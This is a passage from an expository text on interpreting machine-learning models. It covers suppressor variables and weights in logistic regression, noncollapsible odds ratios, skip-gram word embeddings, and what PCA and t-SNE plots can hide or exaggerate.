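However, the researchers got an equally good map without any classifier, by calculating the covariance of each sensor with the correct label. For a linear model trained by ordinary least squares, this covariance always gives the same pattern as the model. A good model's output closely follows the label, so whatever varies with one also varies with the other. The pattern therefore reveals little about the particular model. The three logistic regressions had very different weights but almost the same pattern, and nobody could work out a prediction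 from the pattern alone.

In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend the method to more complicated models. They calculate the pattern from the model's output rather than the correct label, because using the label "would explain the task, not the model". The pattern therefore still depends on the model, but the choice makes less difference as the model becomes more accurate.

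The zero for X₂ in the activation pattern can also mislead. If the device that records X₂ broke and reported 0 for everyone, the share of correct predictions would fall from 97% back to 87%. An engineer deciding which devices need a spare should look at the weights, because the activation pattern would make this one seem unimportant.

Another possible repair is to remove the correlations between features before training. *Whitening*, a standard way to do this, replaces the features with uncorrelated mixtures of them that have equal variances. But *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) shows that in the two-feature problem the model still puts weight on the transformed suppressor. Of the methods it compares, only partial regression removes the suppressor's influence.

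### Odds ratios that change without confounding

An odds ratio can change when the analyst adds a feature, even if the new feature is unrelated to the old one. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) illustrate this in *Making apples from oranges* with a simulated trial that assigns treatment at random. Each patient has a score C, spread evenly from −10 to 10. If the outcome is recovery, its log-odds are C for untreated patients and C + 2.3 for treated ones, so treatment multiplies the odds by 10 for every patient. But if the analyst leaves C out of the regression, the odds ratio is about 1.6, no matter how large the trial is.

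| Patients | Probability of recovery, untreated | Probability of recovery, treated | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = −3 | 0.047 | 0.332 | 10 |
| C = 2 | 0.881 | 0.987 | 10 |
| All patients | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.6 |

Confounding is the usual explanation for a change like this, but it can't be the cause here because treated and untreated patients have the same range of scores. Confounding occurs when some variable influences both who gets the treatment and who recovers.

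The cause is the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds into probabilities. A patient with a score of −9 will almost certainly not recover and a patient with a score of 9 almost certainly will, with or without the treatment. The treatment makes a large difference only to patients with scores in the middle, so the average probability rises by just 12 percentage points.

This also follows from the formula. If an untreated patient has a probability p of recovering, treatment changes it to 10p/(1 + 9p). If every untreated patient had a probability of 0.5, every treated patient would have a probability of 0.91, and the overall odds ratio would be 10. But the graph of the formula is curved, so averaging its results over patients with very different values of p gives a much lower probability than applying it to the average p. Statisticians call this property of odds ratios noncollapsibility. Differences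 and ratios of probabilities don't have it, because adding a constant to p or multiplying p by a constant gives a straight line, so the average result equals the result for the average p.

The treatment has a weight of 2.3 in the regression that includes C and about 0.47 in the one that doesn't. Both weights are correct. The larger one applies when a doctor knows the patient's score, and the smaller one compares treating everybody with treating nobody. The gap is this wide because C strongly affects recovery, and it would vanish if C had no effect. For the same reason, adding a highly predictive feature to a model of film reviews tends to push the other weights away from zero, even if the new feature is unrelated to the others. A difference in the weight on "dull" between two models with different features may therefore be due entirely to this effect.

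Medical journals still publish odds ratios with little attention to the problem. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* (Reinhammar and Waernbaum, 2025) reviews studies of risk factors published in leading medical journals in 2020 and 2021. Of the 58 articles that tried to explain an outcome rather than predict it, 32 used logistic regression, and all of those reported odds ratios. Reinhammar and Waernbaum point out that two studies of the same disease can each adjust for an adequate set of variables and still get odds ratios that aren't comparable.

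### Correlated features and changing signs

Weights can also mislead when features are correlated, because the data may not determine how to divide the weight between them. Suppose a model of film reviews includes length in words and length in characters, both standardized, and the two values are the same in every training review. Weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2 would then all give the same predictions for these reviews. Someone could conclude from the first pair that length in characters doesn't matter, from the second that it matters as much as length in words, and from the third that it counts against a film.

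The penalty used in training may determine which pair of weights the model learns. The sum of squared weights is 1 for the first pair, 0.5 for the second and 13 for the third, so a squared penalty favours the even split. Lasso penalises the sum of absolute values, which is 1, 1 and 5, so it rules out the third pair but does not distinguish between the first two. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) warn neuroscientists that the weights depend on the penalty as well as the data.

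A feature's weight can even change sign when other features are added to the model or removed from it. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may be positively or negatively associated with flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Some invented numbers show how this can happen.

| People who caught flu | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
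| Frail | 160 of 800 (20%) | 50 of 150 (33%) |
| Not frail | 8 of 200 (4%) | 50 of 650 (8%) |
| Everyone | 168 of 1,000 (17%) | 100 of 800 (13%) |

The vaccine halves the odds of flu in both frail and non-frail people. But frail people catch flu more often and are also far more likely to get vaccinated, so flu is more common overall among vaccinated people than among unvaccinated people. A logistic regression with vaccination as its only feature gives it a weight of +0.35. Adding a feature for frailty changes that weight to −0.69. This is a case of confounding, unlike the trial with randomized treatment.

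The first model's weight of +0.35 is the right one for an insurer who wants to predict flu in this population and knows only whether each person has been vaccinated, but it would be a very poor basis for deciding whether to get vaccinated.

Adding more features doesn't always bring a weight closer to the effect a reader has in mind. Suppose smoking raises blood pressure and high blood pressure causes strokes. In a model that predicts strokes from both, the weight on smoking leaves out any harm smoking does through blood pressure. Reinhammar and Waernbaum write that researchers studying risk factors often make the mistake of putting all the variables into one regression and treating each weight as the effect of its variable.

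### Is the model hard to understand, or the world?

Räz replies to Lipton that shifting weights are a problem for learning about the world, not for understanding the model. This reply would also apply to suppressors, although Räz doesn't cite Haufe and colleagues and they don't cite him. In the two-feature problem, raising X₂ by one unit with X₁ fixed lowers the log-odds by 7.0, whatever the starting point. Someone who knows this understands what the function does with X₂, whether or not X₂ is related to the target.

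Räz also argues that this kind of understanding has to come first, because explaining why a model behaves as it does requires relating its behaviour to the world, and that requires knowing what the behaviour is. He adds that people who want to challenge a decision first need to know what the model predicts.

Haufe and colleagues say people want explanations so they can check a model and its data for faults, discover new associations in science, and find out what to change to get a better outcome. They argue that each of these purposes requires knowing whether a feature is related to the target, which a weight doesn't show. For example, a bank's model might give weight to a suppressor. An applicant who changed only that feature could then get a better score without becoming more likely to repay the loan.

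Checking for faults is difficult for the same reason. Suppose some of a classifier's training images carry a watermark, and an inspector finds that the watermark affects the classifier's output. The classifier may be using the watermark as a shortcut because it is more common in one class. Or the watermark may be equally common in every class, and the classifier may only be correcting for how it alters the picture. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out that feature importance scores can't distinguish these cases. The difference matters because a classifier that relies on a shortcut is likely to fail on images without watermarks, while one that only corrects for them may work just as well.

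How much the suppressor examples prove depends on what you take a weight to mean. Lipton mentions a common description, in which the weights of a linear model represent "strengths of association between each feature and the label", and the examples show that this is false. They don't contradict Räz's view that a weight shows how strongly a feature counts in the output. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, therefore go too far when they say that such examples refute the view that linear models are easy to interpret, because the examples refute only one popular way of interpreting them.

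What Räz describes is also enough for some practical purposes. It is enough for the engineer with the spare devices, and Haufe and colleagues mention another case, a developer who wants to find and remove features that the model doesn't use. They also accept that a sparse model leaves fewer features to investigate.

But the weights alone are not enough to answer every question about the model's behaviour, and Räz's distinction helps less here than it seems to. A hospital might ask whether the blood-pressure model gives older patients lower scores. The average score is the same at every age, because older patients have higher blood pressure and the two contributions cancel. Yet the weight of −0.05 per year of age suggests otherwise to anyone who doesn't know how age and blood pressure are related, even though the question is about the model's scores and not about the disease. Räz could consistently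 reply that this relationship is a fact about the patients, but then his definition of understanding a model would exclude much of what a hospital wants to know about its model.

The same weights can also have different effects in different settings, as in a hiring case that Haufe and colleagues raise. Suppose that a company's interviewers score women five points lower than men who would do the job equally well. A model that adds 0.2 to the log-odds of good performance for each interview point, and 1.0 for being a woman, exactly cancels the interviewers' bias. Removing the weight on sex would make the model unfair to women. If another company's interviewers scored everyone fairly, a model with identical weights would favour women over equally able men. A regulator who had only the weights could not tell which model was fair.

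## What does a two-dimensional plot of word embeddings show?

Each weight in a logistic regression belongs to a named feature, such as age or the word "dull", but the numbers in a word embedding have no names. This is one reason people plot the vectors instead of inspecting the numbers. What the plot shows depends on the training that produced the vectors and on the method used to reduce hundreds of numbers per word to two.

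### How skip-gram learns a vector for each word

Word2vec, a program by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google, is one of the best-known ways to learn word vectors. Its skip-gram model learns from plain, unlabeled text to predict which words occur near each word. With a window of two words on either side, the sentence "The plot was dull and predictable" pairs "dull" with "plot", "was", "and" and "predictable".

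Every word gets two vectors, a word vector v for when it is at the centre of the window and a context vector u for when it is a neighbour. The model's prediction depends on their dot product u·v, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. As Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) define it in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, the probability of finding the word c near the word w is

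p(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σₖ exp(u_k · v_w)

where the sum runs over every word k in the vocabulary. For a text of T words and a window of m words on either side, training looks for the vectors that maximise

(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ log p(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ), with j from −m to m, leaving out 0.

The sum over the vocabulary can have millions of terms, which makes this very slow. Mikolov and colleagues therefore also tried an easier task called negative sampling, in which the model only has to tell real pairs from random ones. For each real pair (w, c), the program draws a few random words n and maximises

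log σ(u_c · v_w) + Σₙ log σ(−u_n · v_w)

where σ is the logistic function. If "dull" and "plot" have a dot product of 2, the model gives the pair a probability of 0.88 of being real. The random pairs are essential. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, point out that without them the model could give all words the same vector, with dot products of about 40, and every pair would look real.

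They also note that if one set of vectors is fixed, learning the other is logistic regression. The vector for "dull" is then a list of weights for predicting which words occur near "dull", and the features are the entries of the context vectors. But skip-gram learns the features and weights together, so nothing outside the model describes what each weight applies to.

Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, because they need high dot products with the same context vectors. Goldberg and Levy call this reasoning "very hand-wavy" and write that they "don't really know" why the method produces good representations.

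### Why a single coordinate means nothing

The vectors affect the predictions only through dot products. Suppose the word vector of "dull" is (3, 1) and the context vector of "plot" is (1, 2), with dot product 3 + 2 = 5. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3) and (−2, 1), and the dot product is still 2 + 3 = 5. The first coordinate of "dull" has changed from 3 to −1, but the prediction is the same. Any rotation matrix R preserves dot products, because RᵀR is the identity matrix and so (Ru)·(Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u·v. Even if the words with a high seventh coordinate are all about food, a rotated copy of the model could spread that pattern over many coordinates and make identical predictions.

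More generally, *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can multiply all word vectors by any invertible matrix A without changing any dot product, provided one multiplies the context vectors by the transpose of A's inverse. For example, one can multiply the first coordinate of every word vector by ten and divide the first coordinate of every context vector by ten. The word vector for "dull" becomes (30, 1), the context vector for "plot" becomes (0.1, 2), and their dot product is still 5.

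Unlike a rotation, this stretching changes the angles between word vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The stretching raises the cosine between (3, 1) and another word's vector, (1, 3), from 0.6 to 0.97. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, warn that one embedding may therefore beat another on tests of word similarity largely because of an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions.

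In practice the choice is less arbitrary than this suggests. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the vectors rules out stretching and leaves only rotations and reflections. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, argues that even without special precautions, retraining a model mostly just rotates it. He trained two models on the Russian Wikipedia and listed the words with the 50 highest and 50 lowest values on each coordinate. The two models' lists overlapped much more after he rotated each model's vectors so that the coordinates followed the directions of greatest variance, at least for the first several directions.

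Zobnin also shows that rotation can't make every coordinate easier to interpret. He scores coordinate k by adding up W_ik × W_jk × (W_i·W_j) over all pairs of words i and j, where W_i is the vector of word i and W_ik is its kth entry. The score is high if similar words have similar values on that coordinate. The total over all coordinates is the same for every rotation, so by this measure a rotation can improve some coordinates only by making others worse.

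### Drawing the directions of greatest variance

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the flat view in which the points are most spread out. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the average vector from every word's vector.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C of the coordinates.
3. Find the direction a₁ of length 1 that maximises a₁ᵀCa₁, the variance of the words along it. This is the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and λ₁ is that variance.
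4. Find the direction a₂ with the most variance among those at right angles to a₁. Its variance is λ₂.
5. Plot each word x at the point (a₁·x, a₂·x).

Rotating all the vectors also rotates a₁ and a₂, so the embedding's arbitrary orientation doesn't affect the plot, except that the plot may come out mirrored.

The plot keeps a share of the variance equal to λ₁ + λ₂ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, and this share is usually small. *Towards Learning Cross-Modal Perception-Trace Models* (2019) reports that three components keep 24% of the variance of 300-dimensional word2vec vectors, and 33% for vectors from GloVe, a method that learns from counts of how often words occur together. The third component can't account for more variance than either of the first two, so a two-dimensional plot keeps between 16% and 24% for word2vec and between 22% and 33% for GloVe.

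A two-dimensional plot keeps less of the variance in another set of GloVe vectors. In *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, Raunak, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found that the first 100 of the vectors' 300 principal components hold 52.9% of the variance and the next 100 hold 37.1%, an average of 0.371% each. Because components are ordered by variance, components 3 to 100 must each hold at least 0.371%, or 36.4% together, which leaves at most 16.5% for the first two. The share also depends on the words plotted. A PCA plot of three words loses nothing, because any three points lie in a plane.

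The directions with the most variance aren't always the ones a viewer cares about. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, ran PCA on whole vocabularies and found that a word's position on the first two components visibly depends on how common the word is. They then subtracted the average vector and removed the first three components from word2vec and the first two from GloVe. The reduced vectors matched human ratings of word similarity better than the originals did in 13 of 14 comparisons. For GloVe, the two components they removed are the two that a PCA plot of the vocabulary would show.

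Variance is also a poor guide to which components are useful for classifying film reviews. Raunak and colleagues averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in each text and trained a logistic regression on the averages. It was right 70.7% of the time with the first hundred components, 73.0% with the middle hundred and 75.7% with all 300. With word2vec, however, the first hundred did better than the middle hundred.

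In *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA*, Musil (2019) trained word2vec on Czech text. A small neural network could predict a word's part of speech from its vector with 95% accuracy, but nouns and verbs overlapped on the first two principal components and began to separate only on the third to fifth. Someone who saw only a plot of the first two components might have concluded that the model had learned nothing about grammar.

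### Drawing neighbours with t-SNE

PCA applies the same two directions to every word. t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, instead tries to keep each word near its neighbours. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, set out the steps. The algorithm first turns distances between the original vectors into probabilities. For a word with vector xᵢ, it gives every other word j the probability

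p(j | i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum covers all words except i. Nearby words get high probabilities, and the bandwidth σᵢ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance.

The user sets the bandwidths indirectly by choosing a number called the perplexity. The perplexity of a word's probabilities is e^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j | i) log p(j | i) is their entropy. If a word spreads its probability evenly over 30 others and gives the rest zero, the perplexity is 30, so one can think of it as the effective number of neighbours. Take a word with only three others around it, at distances 1, 2 and 3:

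| | Probability with σ = 1 | Probability with σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Word at distance 1 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Word at distance 2 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Word at distance 3 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| **Perplexity** | **1.7** | **2.8** |

For each word, the program searches for the bandwidth σᵢ that gives the chosen perplexity. A word in a crowded region gets a small bandwidth and an isolated word gets a large one, so both have the same effective number of neighbours. The plot therefore depends on each word's few closest neighbours when the perplexity is low, and on more of its surroundings when the perplexity is higher.

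The program then combines the two probabilities for each pair of words into pᵢⱼ = (p(j | i) + p(i | j)) / n, where n is the number of words. These values add up to 1 over all pairs and form the distribution P. The points on the plot get a similar distribution, Q. If word i is at the point yᵢ, then

qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Z

where Z is the sum of (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹ over all pairs of points. This formula falls off more slowly with distance than the one for the original vectors.

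Finally, the program moves the points to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q is from P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

At each step, two points attract each other if pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ and repel each other if it is smaller. Early on, many programs multiply the attraction by a constant, often 12. Each term in the divergence has pᵢⱼ as a factor, so drawing two close neighbours far apart increases the divergence a lot, while drawing two unrelated words side by side increases it only a little.

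t-SNE computes P, the similarities between words, only from the distances between the original vectors, so rotating the embedding doesn't change P. The divergence that t-SNE minimizes also depends on the plot only through the distances between its points, so rotating or mirroring a finished plot doesn't change how well it fits. Whether a word appears on the left or right of a t-SNE plot therefore has no meaning.

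### Choosing the axes

A viewer with a particular question can choose axes that suit it. Google's Embedding Projector (Smilkov et al., 2016) lets the user define an axis with two searches. It averages the vectors of the items that match each search, and the axis runs from one average to the other. Parallax (Molino, Wang and Zhang, 2019) lets the user write a formula for each axis. A word's position on the axis is usually the cosine similarity between its vector and the one the formula gives.

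One example plots professions on a male axis, the average of the vectors for "he" and "him", and a female axis, the average of those for "she" and "her". "Nurse", "dancer" and "maid" are closest to the female axis, while "boss", "captain" and "commander" are closest to the male one. Because the axes are defined the same way in every embedding, plots of different embeddings can be compared. "Doctor" and "chef" were closer to the male axis in vectors from Twitter than in vectors from Wikipedia and news text. Molino and colleagues add that one would need a statistical test to know whether such shifts are meaningful.

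Another formula separates the senses of an ambiguous word. To remove the fruit sense from "apple", Parallax computes

a − ((a·b)/|b|²) b

where a is the vector for "apple" and b the vector for "fruit". This subtracts the part of a that points along b, so the result is at right angles to "fruit". The words closest to it were all about technology. When Molino and colleagues removed "computer" instead, the closest words were mostly fruits and other foods.

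Chosen axes are easier to interpret than the axes of a PCA plot, but defining an axis by a formula doesn't guarantee that it measures what its author intended. An axis between "he" and "she" separates words by every difference between the two pronouns' contexts in the training text. It would also spread out the names of vegetables, and a viewer could probably invent an explanation for their positions.

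### Neighbours, groups and directions

Smilkov and colleagues interviewed engineers and researchers at their company, who wanted to inspect a point's neighbours in an embedding, find large groups of points, and find directions with a meaning. For many, checking that neighbours were related was an important step towards trusting an algorithm. For example, an engineer working on a song recommender might check that "Stairway to Heaven" is near "Whole Lotta Love" and not near "Let It Go".

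Neighbours are the safest thing to look for, because readers can check them without the plot. Clicking on a point in the Embedding Projector lists its nearest neighbours and their distances. Groups are useful for forming hypotheses. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) suggests checking whether positive and negative words form separate groups, and whether either group contains words that should be neutral, which might indicate bias in the data.

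The best-known directions come from word analogies. Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a vector closer to "Paris" than to any other word. They also used PCA to plot 1,000-dimensional vectors for countries and their capitals, to show that the model had learned the relation without being given any information about what a capital is. On a standard set of analogies, which includes grammatical ones such as "quick" to "quickly", their 300-dimensional skip-gram models were up to 61% accurate.

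The formula for p(c | w) helps to explain why such directions exist. Taking logarithms gives, for any context word c,

u_c · (v_Madrid − v_Spain) = log[p(c | Madrid) / p(c | Spain)] + a constant

where the constant is the same for every c. The difference between two word vectors thus records how much likelier each context is near one word than near the other. Suppose that "mayor" is ten times as likely near "Madrid" as near "Spain", and also ten times as likely near "Paris" as near "France". If the two ratios match in this way for every context word, and the context vectors are varied enough, then Madrid − Spain and Paris − France must be the same vector. Mikolov and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why adding vectors works. The sum of two word vectors favours contexts that are likely near both words, which is why "Vietnam" plus "capital" is close to "Hanoi".

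In real text the ratios match only roughly, and the usual test hides some of the mismatch. For king − man + woman, the expected answer is "queen", and Mikolov and colleagues exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers. But if "man" and "woman" have similar vectors, adding their difference to "king" hardly moves it, and the nearest word may well be "king" itself. With "king" excluded, the answer is likely to be one of its close neighbours, and "queen" is an obvious candidate. A model could therefore pass the test without a consistent direction from male to female.

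A Parallax plot shows the effect of excluding "king" from the possible answers. Its axes are king − man and "woman", and the best answers are the words with the highest combined scores on both. "King" and "queen" scored highest, and "queen" was the best answer only after Molino and colleagues removed "king". Several other words had lower scores that were about equal. "Emperor", "ruler" and "throne" were nearer the king − man axis, but so were the Roman numerals "iii", "iv" and "vi". Kings often have numerals after their names, so the king − man direction includes this naming convention along with anything one might call royalty.

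This objection makes a correct analogy weaker evidence of a precise direction than it appears, but it doesn't show that directions are an illusion. If the vectors had no directional structure, we would have no particular reason to expect "queen" to score far above "emperor" on the combined axes. A fair test would also report the answer without exclusions and the nearest neighbour of "king".

The country plot also depends partly on the choice of words. Because it includes only countries and capitals, the difference between the two groups accounts for much more of the variance than it would in a plot of the whole vocabulary.

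### Why "dull" may be close to "exciting"

The meaning of closeness between two words depends on which vectors one compares. Molino and colleagues trained a GloVe model and kept its word vectors and context vectors separate, whereas the standard program adds them together. The words closest to the word vector of "king" included "emperor", "prince" and "pope", which could replace "king" in a sentence. Those closest to its context vector included "scotland", "kingdom" and "england", which tend to occur beside "king".

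Skip-gram plots normally show word vectors, so neighbours in them are words that could replace each other. "Exciting" can replace "dull" in almost any sentence about a film, such as "The plot was dull". Training therefore gives the two words similar vectors, although a sentiment classifier would give them weights with opposite signs. The vectors still differ somewhat because the words' contexts are not identical. For example, "predictable" probably occurs more often near "dull". How close the vectors are depends on the training text and settings.

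Two words can have similar vectors and still be easy for a classifier to separate. Suppose "dull" is (3, 4, −0.5) and "exciting" is (3, 4, 0.5). Their cosine is 0.98, and a plot of the first two coordinates would put them at the same point. A classifier that gives the third coordinate a weight of 4 and ignores the others scores "dull" −2 and "exciting" +2. Real word2vec vectors contain information about sentiment. In the experiments by Raunak and colleagues, a logistic regression on averaged word2vec vectors classified 77.7% of film reviews correctly, compared with 61.7% for random vectors.

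Similarity scores for longer texts are ambiguous in the same way. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, note that a high score may reflect similar meaning, a related topic or only shared words.

Closeness has a different meaning if the word vectors are trained with sentiment labels. Musil also trained a network to classify Czech film reviews and ran PCA on the word vectors it had learned. The first component ran from insults to words such as "magnificent" and "brilliant", and the second separated intense words from bland ones. "Titanic" was among the words of praise, and so was the number 95, because reviewers often give their rating as a percentage. The title of a comedy rated 29% was among the insults. Musil found no significant trace of parts of speech in these vectors, unlike in those from word2vec. Li and colleagues'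 plot, in which "not good" appeared among the negative words, also came from networks trained on sentiment, so a plot of skip-gram vectors might not show the same thing.

For a classifier that averages word vectors, as in the experiments by Raunak and colleagues, one choice of axis does show how the model uses each word. If the review has n words with vectors v₁ to vₙ, and the classifier has a constant b and a list of weights w, then

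log-odds = b + (w·v₁ + w·v₂ + … + w·vₙ)/n

A plot with w as its axis puts each word at w·v, which, divided by n, is the amount the word adds to the log-odds. "Dull" and "exciting" would be on opposite sides of zero, however close they are in the full space. Rotating the embedding and the weights together doesn't change this plot. The plot is just a list of word weights, like the one in an ordinary logistic regression, and its second dimension adds nothing to that list.

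## What can such a plot hide or invent?

Word vectors often have 300 numbers, and points in 300 dimensions can be arranged in ways that a flat plot can't reproduce. In 300 dimensions, 301 points can all be equally far from one another, while in a plane only three can, as the corners of an equilateral triangle. A flat plot of the 301 points therefore has to show some pairs farther apart than others.

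The error can't be small, because some pair of points must appear more than eight times as far apart as another pair, although the true distances are equal. Suppose the closest two points on the plot are 1 cm apart and the farthest two are D cm apart. Discs of radius ½ cm centred on the points don't overlap, and they all fit inside a disc of radius D + ½ cm centred on any one of the points. Comparing areas gives 301 × ¼ ≤ (D + ½)², so D is at least 8.1. The ratio grows roughly with the square root of the number of points.

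Crowding also creates false neighbours. If a plot of 10,000 words is divided into 2,500 small squares, fewer than 2,500 words can have a square to themselves, so more than 7,500 must share one. If the original vectors are scattered at random over a high-dimensional sphere, no two are likely to be close, so all these neighbours are false. Li and Mossel use this argument to prove that every method of plotting such points, not just t-SNE, puts almost all of them next to a point that was far away in the original space.

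A flat plot can misrepresent which word vectors are neighbours, even though real word vectors aren't scattered at random. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) ask how many dimensions a picture needs to keep each point's listed neighbours close and everything else further away. Suppose that "food" has a hundred neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other. In a plane, at most five points can be closer to "food" than a given distance while staying at least that distance from one another, so the plot must misplace most of the hundred.

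For nearly every list of which points are neighbours, the number of dimensions needed to reproduce the list grows with the logarithm of the number of points, even if the plot may blur the line between neighbours and non-neighbours somewhat. If a single distance cut-off in ordinary flat space must separate them exactly, most lists for 300 points need about 20 dimensions. In a typical list, however, each point is a neighbour of half the others, which isn't true of the words in any vocabulary. Snoeck and colleagues get a similar result, with slightly slower growth, when every point has the same small number of neighbours. The theorems prove that some neighbours must be wrong, but not how many.

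### How t-SNE exaggerates clusters

t-SNE can also make weak clusters look strong. As Bergam, Snoeck and Verma prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025), adding the same constant to all the squared distances between the original vectors leaves the plot unchanged. This follows from the formula for p(j | i). Adding C to every squared distance multiplies each term exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|²/2σᵢ²) by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). That factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities are the same for any bandwidth, the program chooses the same bandwidths as before, and it never uses the original distances again.

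Suppose a vocabulary has a group of food words and a group of weather words. Any two words in the same group are 1 apart, and any two in different groups are 3 apart. Giving each word its own extra dimension, where that word has the value √50 and all others have 0, adds 100 to every squared distance.

| | Original vectors | With 100 added to each squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within a group | 1 | 10.05 |
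| Distance between groups | 3 | 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The silhouette score measures how well separated clusters are. If a is a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the point's score is b − a divided by the larger of the two. The dataset's score is the average over all points, and is close to 0 when the clusters are barely separate. The two vocabularies in the table have very different scores, but t-SNE produces the same plot for both.

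Bergam and colleagues tried this on measurements of gene activity in 2,638 blood cells, with 50 numbers per cell. They constructed an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters, and its t-SNE plot was hard to tell from the plot of the real data. Many researchers reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE, which breaks the exact equality, but in further experiments datasets with very different cluster strengths still produced similar plots after this step.

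Whether this is a fault depends on what the viewer concludes from the plot. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the distances, so each cell in the impostor keeps the same nearest neighbour, second nearest and so on. A viewer would be right to conclude that the cells in a cluster are closer to each other than to the rest in both datasets, but wrong to conclude that there is a wide gap between clusters in the impostor.

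Independent noise with variance s² in each of d dimensions adds about 2ds² to every squared distance. Adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change a t-SNE plot, so t-SNE can find clusters that such noise would otherwise obscure. But the same property makes the plot unstable when all the distances are nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues produced several completely different plots of 200 equidistant points by changing the squared distances between them by no more than about 1%.

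### One point too many, and outliers that vanish

Adding a single point can also hide clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two round clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. A PCA plot of the same data hardly changed.

In high dimensions, the points in a cluster are typically closer to its average than to each other. If a cluster has a variance of 1 in each of 2,000 dimensions, two of its points are typically about √4,000, or 63, apart, but each is only about √2,000, or 45, from the centre. If two clusters are fairly close together, their points are not much further from the average of both. The added point was therefore the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and t-SNE pulled them all towards it. The effect is stronger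 at low perplexity.

Outliers have the opposite problem, because t-SNE places them too close to the other points. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a finished plot with many points, the gap between one point and all the others can't be much more than 3.3 times the width of the rest, no matter how far away the point was in the original data. If the rest are less than one unit across, the limit is about 3.3 units. In their experiments, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the width.

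t-SNE can hide outliers because it gives each one as many effective neighbours as any other point. If an outlier were drawn far from all its neighbours, its q values would be much smaller than its p values, and the attraction would pull it back towards them. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions that included 50 frauds, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in.

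### When the best score gives a useless picture

t-SNE looks for the plot with the lowest divergence between P and Q, but that plot may show nothing. If all the original points are equally far apart, every pᵢⱼ is the same. A perfect match requires every qᵢⱼ to be the same too, so all the distances on the plot must be equal. With more than three points, that is possible only if all of them are in the same place. The best t-SNE plot of 301 equidistant points is therefore a single dot.

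Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost equidistant, and Li and Mossel prove that the best t-SNE plot puts nearly all of them in a tiny region. Their theorem assumes the same fixed bandwidth for every point. In practice, t-SNE adjusts each point's bandwidth to match the perplexity, which magnifies small differences in distance, and it may not find the best plot. When Li and Mossel ran t-SNE with mostly standard settings on 1,000 points from a sphere in 20 dimensions, the points first drew together and then spread out again. A user would therefore normally see a cloud whose internal arrangement can't be trusted. Even in five dimensions, many points appeared beside others from a different part of the sphere.

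Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, note that a plot with a lower divergence can show the clusters less well. They also study data that has no clusters and is spread evenly in all directions around a centre. For this data, they construct infinitely many arrangements in which the attraction and repulsion on every point balance, and some of these contain false clusters. The result depends on two conjectures that they have not proved, and the algorithm would not necessarily settle in any particular one of these arrangements. Still, the result helps to explain why the starting positions matter so much.

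### What t-SNE gets right

t-SNE has some guarantees in its favour. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, call a cluster fully visible if any two of its points are at most half as far apart on the plot as either is from any point outside it. They prove that t-SNE very probably makes every cluster visible if two conditions hold. Distances within each cluster must be similar, and squared distances between clusters must exceed those within them by a margin that grows slowly with the number of points.

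For round clusters of equal spread in d dimensions, the centres need to be only about d^¼ apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, although each cluster has a radius of about d^½. In 10,000 dimensions, the separation is about 10 and the radius about 100.

The proof covers early exaggeration, the opening phase in which the program multiplies the attraction. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) had already shown that each cluster on the plot shrinks exponentially fast in this phase. With standard settings, their result applies to up to about 20,000 points, fewer than the words in many vocabularies. They argue, without a full proof, that two clusters are extremely unlikely to shrink to the same place.

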